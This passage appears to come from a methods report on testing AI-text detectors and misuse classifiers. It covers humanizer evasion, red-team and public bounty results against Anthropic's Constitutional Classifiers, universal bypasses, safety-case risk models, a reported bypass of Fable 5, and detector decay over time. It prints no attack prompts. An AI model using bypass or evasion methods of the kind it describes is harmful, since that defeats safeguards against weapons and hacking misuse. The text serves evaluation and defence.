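Nobody has measured TV for the generators people use, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate the probability of each. Sadasivan and colleagues made a coarse estimate by sorting the vocabulary into five groups and comparing sequences of groups in web text with those in the output of four GPT-2 models. The estimated TV fell as the models got larger. Sorting words into groups discards most of the differences between texts, so the true values must be higher. It is uncertain whether the trend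 continues, since developers train current generators to be useful rather than to imitate the average web page.

The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text also has no single value. Schnell argues that neither human nor AI writing is one stable source, and that AI writing varies with the model, the instructions and later editing. A generator's output could be easy to distinguish from student writing in general but hard to distinguish from one particular student's writing.

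A working detector gives a lower bound on TV, because TV must be at least as large as any detector's true margin over chance. In Desai and colleagues' study, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts with no false flags, so the TV for those collections was probably at least about 0.97. But a failing detector does not show that TV is small. Wang and colleagues found that four detectors caught 5% to 20% of humanized versions of US government texts at an FPR of 5%. When they asked a general-purpose decision model who had written each text, it caught 57%.

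The theorem also assumes that the detector has only the text. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposes that a company store everything its generator writes and search the store for close matches, which does not depend on how human the text looks. Sadasivan and colleagues found that this method still worked after one rewrite, but its accuracy fell below 60% after five. The method also requires the company to keep its users' conversations. A watermark instead changes the generator's output so that TV increases.

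The theorem also doesn't account for how much evaders damage a text by making it match human writing. In human ratings collected by Sadasivan and colleagues, only about 35% of the rewritten passages got a perfect score, and they expected the damage to shrink as rewriting models improved. Three years later, commercial humanizers were still changing numbers and names in many of the texts they processed.

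## Testing misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier needs an adaptive test, just as a detector of AI output does. But the test has to measure something different, because what counts as harm depends on the definition used, real misuse is rare and seldom labelled, and an attacker may need only one method that works.

### Who decides what is harmful

A tester who has a generator write an essay knows that AI wrote it. A tester of misuse classifiers has no comparable fact to show whether a question about flaws in a company's software is harmful, since the company's own engineers and someone planning to break in could ask it in the same words. The developer therefore writes a definition of harm, and every error rate depends on that definition.

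In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories that its classifiers for hacking requests to Fable 5 are meant to separate. "Prohibited" requests, such as help with ransomware, mostly benefit attackers. "High-risk dual use" includes penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. "Low-risk dual use" includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign" use includes debugging. Anthropic wants to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, and treats most blocks on benign requests as false positives.

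Suppose these classifiers flag 1,000 requests, of which 50 are prohibited, 150 high-risk, 500 low-risk and 300 benign. If only the benign ones count as errors, 30% of the flags are wrong. If the low-risk ones count too, 80% are wrong. A security firm whose staff had lawful reasons for all 150 high-risk requests would also count those as errors, which raises the figure to 95%. Testers should publish their definition of an error and a separate flag rate for each category.

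Definitions also change between versions. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, it rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail. Permitted uses are hard to define because much of the knowledge that helps people make vaccines or medicines could also help them make weapons. A fair comparison of two versions needs the same requests and the same labels for both, preferably from biologists who do not work for the developer.

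### Why effort is the main measure

A classifier that blocks 99% of attacks gives little protection if the other 1% includes a method that anyone can copy. Researchers call such a method a jailbreak, or bypass. The most serious kind is a universal bypass, which works on most forbidden requests in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal bypasses. One leaked answer is rarely enough for someone without training who wants to make a weapon. They need detailed answers to most of the questions that come up, and the answers have to be reliable because an untrained person can't check them.

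Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a multi-step process. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a perfect universal bypass, it would be 100%. The model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and an attacker who already knows some of them needs fewer answers.

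A tester measures both how much effort people need to find a universal bypass and what share of harmless requests the classifier blocks, because a classifier that blocked every request would be impossible to bypass but useless.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on example requests and answers. An AI system writes these examples using a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that describe permitted and forbidden content. In the first generation, one classifier checked each request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway.

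Sharma and colleagues recruited red teamers, people who look for weaknesses in a system by attacking it with its owner's permission, to test a prototype. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on experience, available time and ethical judgement, and estimate that 183 actively participated. They gave the red teamers a description of the system and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a bypass that got the system to answer all ten.

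An automatic grader compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half that model's score. For most of the programme, participants could learn which answers had passed and try once more.

Red teamers worked an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) without submitting a universal bypass. Of 113 reports, nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-score standard. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no red teamer got more than six, even with all of that person's reports combined. The questions also varied in difficulty. About 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and four contained an answer to the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

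One report did appear to answer everything. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it against the classifier. That is reasonable in a test of the classifier alone, but in a test of the whole product it should count, because an attacker benefits from a software fault as much as from a classifier's mistake. PCAST applied the same reasoning when it refused to let fingerprint researchers remove apparent clerical errors.

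The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impractical. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version, aimed at chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 4.4% of 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts succeeded against the model with these classifiers, compared with 86% without them.

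The thousands of hours without a universal bypass and the 0.38-point rise in refusals therefore come from different systems. Quoting the two figures together credits the second system with the robustness of the first, which refused nearly half of all requests.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system guarded by the new technique to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got detailed answers to all eight, one of them with what the company judged to be a universal bypass. Anthropic counted as participants only the 339 people who passed at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours. All 13,960 visitors together spent more than 10,000 hours. Either total could be given as the time taken to find the universal bypass, depending on whom one counts, but neither measures how long the winning team worked.

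The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants could have an answer graded at once, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although normally it could have responded to the attacks it saw.

### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement. A probe, a program that uses very little compute, reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the request and answer together. According to Anthropic, this adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

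The researchers measured refusals in a shadow deployment, in which a system normally scores live traffic without acting on it. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

Red teamers then made about 198,000 attempts to bypass the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They tried to get answers to eight questions about the same four kinds of weapon, and an answer again counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues define a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that gets answers to more than five of the eight. Participants found one, after a reported 30 hours, and none found a universal bypass that worked on all eight.

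The researchers compare this system with three earlier ones:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
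| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The evidence that the newest system is harder to bypass is weaker than the falling rate suggests. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If each query had an independent chance of success, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The queries are far from independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The test conditions also changed, with higher rewards, sample questions for participants and four new questions in the later rounds.

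The 0.05% figure isn't directly comparable with the original system's 0.38%, although Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals over an unguarded model in a small sample, while the 0.05% is the share of a month's traffic that the classifiers flagged. The newest system refused about a third less often than the rebuilt first-generation system in the table. The two intermediate systems refused even less often, but the newest one needed much less compute.

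Bypassing a misuse classifier can make a model's answers less accurate, so a grader's pass mark does not establish how useful those answers are. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two earlier attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Testers of misuse classifiers should measure this loss of accuracy for each bypass, just as testers of AI-text detectors should check whether a humanizer changes the facts.

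### What a 0.05% refusal rate means in use

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of which are real misuse. Its classifier flags 5,000 exchanges (0.05%) and catches 90 of the 100, so only 1.8% of its flags are correct. A TPR of 90% and an FPR of about 0.049% would be excellent for a detector of AI-written essays, but most flags are wrong here because only one exchange in 100,000 is misuse.

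The harm from the 4,910 wrong flags depends on how the service responds to a flag. If it sends the request to a weaker model, some people get a slightly worse answer, but if it closes accounts after a single flag, thousands of innocent users could lose theirs.

The ten missed cases are much harder to find because they are scattered among 9,995,000 unflagged exchanges. Someone who read a random million of those would expect to find one. A drop in the TPR would also be hard to notice. If it fell from 90% to 50%, the classifier would flag 4,960 exchanges instead of 5,000, a change that ordinary variation in traffic would hide. Developers therefore rely on staged attacks to learn how much their classifiers miss.

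### Why hours without a bypass give no bound

The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply to 1,736 hours without a universal bypass as it could to 1,736 essays without a false flag. It would limit the rate to about one bypass per 580 hours, but it needs independent items drawn at random from those the system will face. Hours of red-teaming aren't independent, because a participant's fortieth hour builds on the previous 39. They aren't a random sample either, because the participants are volunteers whom a company selected, and no sampling procedure connects them to the people who will attack the system later.

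The chance of success also changes over time. In the 2025 public challenge, nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and then four participants did in the last two. If success had been equally likely throughout the week, the chance of all four successes falling in those two days would have been about 0.7%. Participants had been learning, and Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day. A count taken on the fifth day would have made the system look stronger than it was.

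Participants in the bounty on the third system in the table above found no bypass that got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal bypasses for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, announced an automated technique that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. Attackers can get far more done in an hour with such a tool than without it.

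As with tests of evasion, a report should say who tried to bypass the classifier and under what conditions. For example, it could say that "183 people with this much information, this reward and this much time found no method that met this standard." Readers can then judge whether the attackers they worry about are better equipped.

### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute has used its own specialists to measure the effort needed to bypass safeguards, which makes the figures easier to compare over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal bypass for biological misuse in the older system and more than 7 hours in the newer one, roughly 40 times as long.

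The 40-fold figure rests on one test of each system. The testers needed only a publicly known weakness in the first test but a new method in the second, so much of the increase may reflect whether the developer had fixed known problems. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. It also warns that getting an answer from a model does not establish that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

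Safeguards improved very unevenly. The Institute found universal bypasses in every system it had tested, and some recent systems could be bypassed with basic, widely available methods. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that it took about 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute's red team, which Davies leads, later needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A developer that publishes only the bypass time for its best-defended subject gives a misleading picture of its other safeguards.

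More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in their resistance. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into their defences. Testers therefore can't infer a new model's resistance from its general ability.

### The Institute's five steps

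The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out a procedure for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. They may stop harmful answers, keep dangerous users out, or maintain the other safeguards over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, fixed sets of attacks and automated attacks, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
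4. Plan regular reassessment, because new bypasses will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are enough, write down the reasoning, and share it with outside reviewers.

Stating the requirement before the test prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that a bypass affecting six of eight questions was acceptable. The evidence for release also includes the reassessment plan, so a developer with a strong red-team result but no plan to repeat the test has not completed the procedure.

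The five steps don't specify how much effort is enough. Seven hours of expert work might deter a curious teenager but be trivial for a determined group. Setting a threshold requires estimating how much harm the delay prevents.

### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an estimate for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

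Specialists first write a set of requests that cover the steps towards a particular harm. Red teamers then try to get answers to them, and the developer plots how many answers each red teamer has obtained against the time they have spent on evasion. Closing red teamers' accounts would slow the search, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them. It then adds to their time however long a novice would need to get a new account, which a separate team estimates.

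These curves feed a model of how long a harmful project takes. Let *r* be the number of answers someone needs, *Q* the number they can use per day, and *E*(*r*) the extra time needed to get past the safeguards for all of them. With an unguarded assistant, the answers take *r*/*Q* days. With a guarded one, the same chance of success takes longer to reach:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

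Here *p* is the chance of success after a given time. The safeguards reduce risk because some people give up before they get that far.

In an invented example, novices make 100 attempts a year at a harmful project. Each attempt requires 300 answers from an AI assistant, and a novice can use 10 a day, so the work takes 30 days if the assistant has no safeguards. Red-team results imply that evading safeguards adds 60 days. Anyone who finishes the work has a 5% chance of success.

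| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 180 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Guarded assistant, using the red team's times | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Guarded assistant, if attackers evade it twice as fast as the red team | 60 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Assistant after someone publishes an easy universal bypass | 30 | 40 | 2.0 |

The guarded AI assistant adds 0.4 expected successes a year compared with having no assistant. The developer multiplies this by the expected damage per success and compares the result with a limit it set beforehand.

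Clymer and colleagues pair the estimate with three policies. The developer does not release a system whose estimated risk exceeds the limit. After release, it continues red-teaming, possibly through a bounty programme, and reruns the estimate as new bypasses appear. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to pass the limit because novices' projects take time, but that result depends on invented inputs. A month would be far too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days of finding a bypass, and they leave such cases as an open problem.

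They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Nobody has good data on how many people attempt such projects or when they give up. The model is more useful for finding which inputs matter than for reliably estimating deaths or dollar losses.

### Who the testers are

In the invented example, expected successes double if real attackers evade the safeguards twice as fast as the red team did. A red team that is unskilled or doesn't try hard therefore makes a system look safer than it is, and no later step in the calculation corrects this.

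Clymer and colleagues want the developer to hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and to give them at least as much information and access as a novice attacker would have. The contractors should earn a bonus for success and hold no shares in the company, since a bypass could delay a release that would raise the shares' value. The developer should also run a public bounty to bring in a wider range of people and methods.

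The programme run by Sharma and colleagues met several of these conditions, with outside participants, payment for results and a description of the system. But they acknowledge that their participants represent only some possible attackers, and that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. Participants had also passed a check of their ethical judgement, a step that criminals would try to avoid.

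A company can check its testers' skill by giving them an older system with a known universal bypass, without telling them about the bypass. If they can't find one in a few weeks, their failure to bypass the new system is only weak evidence that it is strong.

### Bounties as continuing measurement

A bounty programme that stays open after release can show when a classifier that passed its tests has become easier to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* treats bounty reports as a continuous signal of risk. Anthropic pays for reports of universal bypasses and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for signs of others. Some of its evidence on how well its classifiers work comes from red-teaming earlier versions, so it is more important to keep testing the current one.

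Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer also buy bypasses on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A falling price would itself be a useful measurement, because it suggests that the safeguards have become easier to bypass.

A month without reports is hard to interpret because it may mean that the classifier is strong, that the reward is too small or that the best researchers have moved on to another company's model. A developer should therefore publish the number of active participants, their estimated hours and the reward alongside the number of reports. Some people who find flaws never report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that outside researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found.

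A single report of a bypass can also have large consequences if nobody has agreed how to grade it. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to it and to its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

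Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that thousands of hours of testing by several organisations had found no universal bypass, but that someone would probably find one eventually. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others.

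Around the same time, an AI hacker claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 with a prompt, but Anthropic denied that it was a real bypass, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Such disputes are hard to settle when the company that built the classifier also decides what counts as a failure.

Anthropic has since proposed a draft severity scale, developed with partner companies. The scale rates a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. A bypass that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, no matter how easily it works.

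Under this scale, a bypass can become less severe even if the classifier stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a bypass that makes a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. The bypass would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would get the lowest rating now that every scanner detects it. A severity rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the assessors used for comparison.

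## Tracking how accuracy changes after release

To find out how long a published error rate stays valid, a tester has to repeat the measurement. A simple repeat doesn't show what caused a change, because the generators, the human-made material and the detector itself may all have changed since the last round. The following procedure keeps these causes apart:

1. Freeze the detector by recording its version, settings and threshold, and save a copy or ask the maker to keep that version available.
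2. Build an anchor set from human-made items and the output of generators that people use at the start, and never change it.
3. Every three to six months, collect new items. These are the output of generators released since the last round, made with the same prompts as before, and human-made items from the same months.
4. Run the frozen detector on the anchor set and the new items.
5. Run the maker's current version on the same items.
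6. Plot the TPR for each generator and the FPR for each group of people by date, with one curve for the frozen detector and another for the updated one.

### Reading the two curves

An invented detector has these TPRs in four half-yearly rounds:

| Round | Frozen, anchor items | Frozen, new generators | Updated, anchor items | Updated, new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 92% | 90% |
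| 2 | 92% | 78% | 93% | 89% |
| 3 | 92% | 61% | 90% | 85% |
| 4 | 92% | 55% | 81% | 84% |

The frozen detector's score on the anchor items should stay the same in every round. If it changes, the maker has changed the software or the tester has prepared the files differently. The prompts and the frozen detector stayed the same, so the new generators caused its fall from 90% to 55% on the new items. By the fourth round, the updated detector catches 84% of the new items, 29 points more than the frozen one. However, the updates also make it miss more of the anchor items.

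The same comparison works for false positives. If the frozen detector flags 0.5% of the human-written anchor texts but 1.5% of this year's student essays, either student writing has changed or the essays differ from the anchor texts in some other way, such as length.

A school that downloads a free detector and never replaces it will see accuracy roughly follow the frozen curve. A subscriber to a commercial service will see accuracy follow the updated curve, but only while the company keeps updating the detector. Many commercial detectors run as web services that offer no old versions. BitMind froze a production snapshot of its constantly changing system for the tests in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, so providing a fixed version is possible. Without one, a tester can still use the anchor set to notice when the service has changed.

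Updating a detector can greatly improve its accuracy. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on rewrites by the same model version it was tested on, the median TPR across 23 versions was 99.9%. In that experiment, text from the versions that had evaded older detectors could therefore still be distinguished from human writing, and the older detectors had only lacked examples of it.

### How reuse spoils a test set

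A frozen detector cannot learn from a test, so a tester can run it on the same items indefinitely. Reusing items is riskier with a detector that is still being updated, because sending an essay to a web service gives the company a copy, which it may add to its training data. If it does, the updated detector's accuracy curve rises even though the detector has become no better at recognising new material.

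One defence against a company training its detector on the anchor items is to make them all at the start and divide them at random into batches. With 2,500 items in five batches of 500, the tester sends the first batch again in each later round, along with a batch the company has never seen. If the updated detector catches 97% of the AI-made items in the old batch and 85% in the new one, the company has probably trained on the old items, and 85% is the figure to publish. With 250 AI-made items in each batch, a 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

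### What malware researchers learned about dates

Malware researchers ran into this problem earlier, because attackers keep replacing the programs that malware classifiers have learned to recognise. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three rules for a fair test:

- Every training item is older than every test item.
- In each test period, the harmless and malicious programs come from the same dates.
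- The test contains malware in the proportion that occurs in real use.

They applied the rules to 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. When they split the apps at random between training and test data, regardless of year, the well-known classifier Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85. When they trained it on the 2014 apps and tested it month by month on the next four years, its score averaged 0.50. A neural network's score fell from 0.84 to 0.49. The random split had let both classifiers train on relatives of the test malware that appeared only after it.

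*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes AI-GenBench, which applies the first rule to image detectors using 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024. Testers of text detectors often break the second rule by comparing human writing from before 2022 with AI writing from this year. A detector can then score well by recognising when a text was written rather than whether AI wrote it. Testers could check for this by measuring the false positive rate separately on recent human writing done under supervision.

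The third rule matters because F1 depends on the base rate. One version of Drebin had an F1 of 0.39 on a test with 10% malware and 0.80 on a test with 90%. TPR and FPR don't depend on the base rate. The estimated base rate also needs updating. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns that the 10% estimate for Android malware dates from 2019 and may no longer hold. It also warns that a "lucky" split date makes a classifier look more durable than it is.

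Kan and colleagues summarise a decline with the area under time (AUT). For *N* periods with performance *P*₁ to *P*_N, it is

AUT = [1 ÷ (*N* − 1)] × Σ (*P*_k + *P*_(k+1)) ÷ 2,

where the sum runs over neighbouring periods. A detector with TPRs of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% has an AUT of 0.67, the same as one that catches 67% in every period. A buyer choosing today would much prefer the steady one. Drebin's overall 0.50 likewise combines 0.75 in the first three months with 0.14 in the last three. Kan and colleagues therefore also calculate AUT over shorter windows, and they prefer a separate figure for each month to a running total, which smooths out sudden falls. *EXE-Bench* (2026) adds that such an area ignores how many samples lie behind each point, so a month with ten samples counts as much as one with ten thousand.

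A detector's AUC can stay high while its accuracy at a fixed threshold declines. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware classifier trained on three months of data and tested on each later month of a 14-month collection. Its AUC never fell below 0.9986. But the threshold chosen for an FPR of 0.1% produced 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another, and the higher rate means 6,200 false alarms per million harmless files instead of 1,000. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total, and the classifier caught only 70% to 96% of it each month. A version retrained every month kept its FPR at or below 0.19% in all but one month, when it reached 0.34%. In the last two months, the retrained version caught 99.5% of the malware, and the original caught 96.2%.

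### Three years of images from X

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tracked detectors over a longer period without retraining them. They took 10,866 AI-generated images, posted between 2023 and 2025, from X posts that users had corrected through Community Notes. They added an equal number of real images posted with misleading captions, matching the two groups by year. They then tested three dedicated detectors (SPAI, RINE and B-Free) and three general-purpose models (Gemma 3 27B, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini) on all the images and reported results for each half-year.

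The true positive rate (TPR) of all six detectors fell by roughly 16 to 36 percentage points between early 2023 and late 2025, while their false positive rates stayed roughly level. RINE's TPR fell from 74.7% to 39.3%.

A half-life turns such a fall into a rate. If a quantity shrinks by the same proportion every year, and falls from *A* to *B* in *t* years, it halves every

*t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*A* ÷ *B*) years.

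The midpoints of the first and last half-years are 2.5 years apart, so RINE's TPR has a half-life of 2.5 × 0.693 ÷ 0.641, or about 2.7 years. This figure overstates how long RINE stays useful, because it assumes that TPR falls towards zero. A detector that guesses still flags some AI-made images, so a failing detector's TPR falls towards its FPR instead. A half-life of 2.7 years would put RINE's TPR at about 20% in mid-2028, well below its FPR.

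The margin over chance, TPR minus FPR, does fall to zero when a detector becomes useless. Chrysidis and colleagues give RINE's accuracy for the two periods, 74.2% and 54.0%, and the FPR follows from it if each period contains equal numbers of real and AI-made images. Accuracy is then the average of the TPR and the share of real images that RINE correctly passes, so

FPR = 1 + TPR − 2 × accuracy.

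This gives an FPR of about 26% in early 2023 and 31% in late 2025. RINE's margin therefore fell from 48 points to 8, and its half-life is about one year. The same calculation is possible for Gemma 3, but the study's text gives only TPRs for the periods for B-Free and Grok:

| System | TPR, early 2023 | TPR, late 2025 | Half-life of TPR | Margin, early 2023 | Margin, late 2025 | Half-life of margin |
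|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 2.7 years | 48 points | 8 points | 1.0 year |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 3.3 years | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 5.9 years | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% | 6.2 years | 51 points | 31 points | 3.4 years |

The assumption of equal numbers of real and AI-made images may be wrong, because Chrysidis and colleagues balanced them by year rather than half-year. RINE's half-life would be about 0.6 years if AI-made images were 40% of the late 2025 sample, and about 1.5 years if they were 60%. With only two data points, we also can't tell whether the decline was steady or happened in a few steps.

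#### Problems with the labels and the selection

Nobody knows for certain which of these images came from a generator. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned labels by searching the notes for keywords and having Gemma 3 read each post, image and note. When they checked 100 images of each kind by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels and 92% of the "miscaptioned" ones. Labeling errors at a constant rate shrink every margin by the same proportion, so they don't affect the half-life. A rising error rate would affect it, but can't explain most of RINE's decline. If a fifth of the "AI-generated" labels had become wrong by late 2025, that alone would have lowered RINE's measured TPR only from 75% to about 66%.

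Two other problems probably exaggerate the decline. As generators improve, more of the images labelled real may be unrecognised AI-made ones, and a detector that correctly flags them gets a higher false positive rate. General-purpose models may also have seen the older images, or similar ones, in training, which would inflate their accuracy on those images.

The way the images were selected has the opposite effect. The collection contains only images that someone had marked as misleading, so it probably lacks the most convincing fakes. It also lacks posts that X or their authors had deleted.

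The labels may also favour two of the general-purpose models. Gemma 3 helped to label the images and was then tested on them. Grok accounts for 47% of the mentions of particular AI systems in the notes on images, and some notes link to its replies as evidence. If the writer of a note relied on Grok's reply, the test partly measures whether Grok gives the same answer again.

Finally, this study tracks accuracy by the date of the images, not by the time since the detector's release. RINE came out in 2024, so the images from 2023 are older than the detector. To learn how long a detector stays accurate after release, a tester should measure time from the release date.

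### Falls and rises that have other causes

In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) argues that detectors of AI-written code also have a short useful life. The study used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one solution from each of seven generators. Two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, were 50% accurate on every generator, which Djire attributes to changes in the generators.

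The results don't support that explanation. The reported scores imply that both detectors flagged all the AI-written solutions and all 18 human ones, so the TPR and FPR were both 100%. The accuracy figure doesn't show this, since detectors that flagged nothing would also have scored 50%. A new generator cannot cause false flags on human code, and the same 18 human solutions were used for all seven generators. GPT-Sniffer's developers built it to recognise ChatGPT's code, but it did just as badly when ChatGPT was the generator. The kind of code, the threshold or an error in running the detectors would each explain the results better.

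The study also has no time axis. All seven generators come from one dataset, published in early 2024, and Djire does not order them by release date. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't show a change over time, however a researcher divides it. Eighteen human solutions are too few to measure a moderate FPR precisely. If a detector flagged three of them, its true FPR could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%.

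Plotting accuracy against time can also mislead. In *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to find the AI-written passages in texts written by people and AI systems together. For one of these detectors, newer generators seemed easier to detect. Its F1 score rose by 0.11 for each year later a generator was released, a trend very unlikely to be due to chance.

Tolstykh and colleagues advise against this reading. The oldest generators in the test, such as ruGPT from 2022 and the first Llama model from 2023, were also small models that supplied little of the detector's training data. The detector's F1 was 0.48 on generators with up to 8 billion parameters and 0.83 on the leading commercial models, which provided more than 90% of the test texts. For a second detector, the trend was less than half as steep and could easily have been due to chance.

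Their explanation is plausible, but the data can't separate the effect of a generator's size from the effect of its share of the detector's training data. In another of their tests, removing a whole family of generators from the training data barely lowered the F1 score, which suggests that size may matter independently. A tester could settle the question by training a detector on equal amounts of data from small and large generators released in the same year, then comparing its accuracy on each.

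Release date is best treated as a rough substitute for how unfamiliar a generator is to the detector. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) found that face-swap detectors gave worse probabilities on generators whose fakes they recognised poorly. After Biswas allowed for how well a detector recognised each generator's fakes, the generator's release period made no further difference, although the study had set out to show that the probabilities get worse with each new period.

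Image detectors retrained on the same dataset also differed in how much worse they did on newer generators. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), SPAI's AUC was about 0.82 both on all 33 generators and on the 14 newest. RINE's was 0.856 on all 33 and 0.837 on the 14 newest, and DINO-MAC's was 0.915 and 0.856. A half-life measured for one detector is therefore weak evidence about another's, or even about the same detector's after retraining.

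### Monitoring without labels

Most users of detectors never learn which items were AI-made. They see only the share that the detector flags. To estimate the true share, they can use the same correction as the university that did not know its base rate:

true share = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

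A detector's monthly flag rate can stay the same while its TPR falls. Suppose a website's detector flags 20% of submissions every month and has an FPR of 2%. If the TPR is still 90%, the true share of AI-made submissions is about 20%. If the TPR has slipped to 60%, the true share is about 31%.

| Actual TPR | True AI-made share | AI-made share of unflagged items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
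| 75% | 25% | 8% |
| 60% | 31% | 16% |

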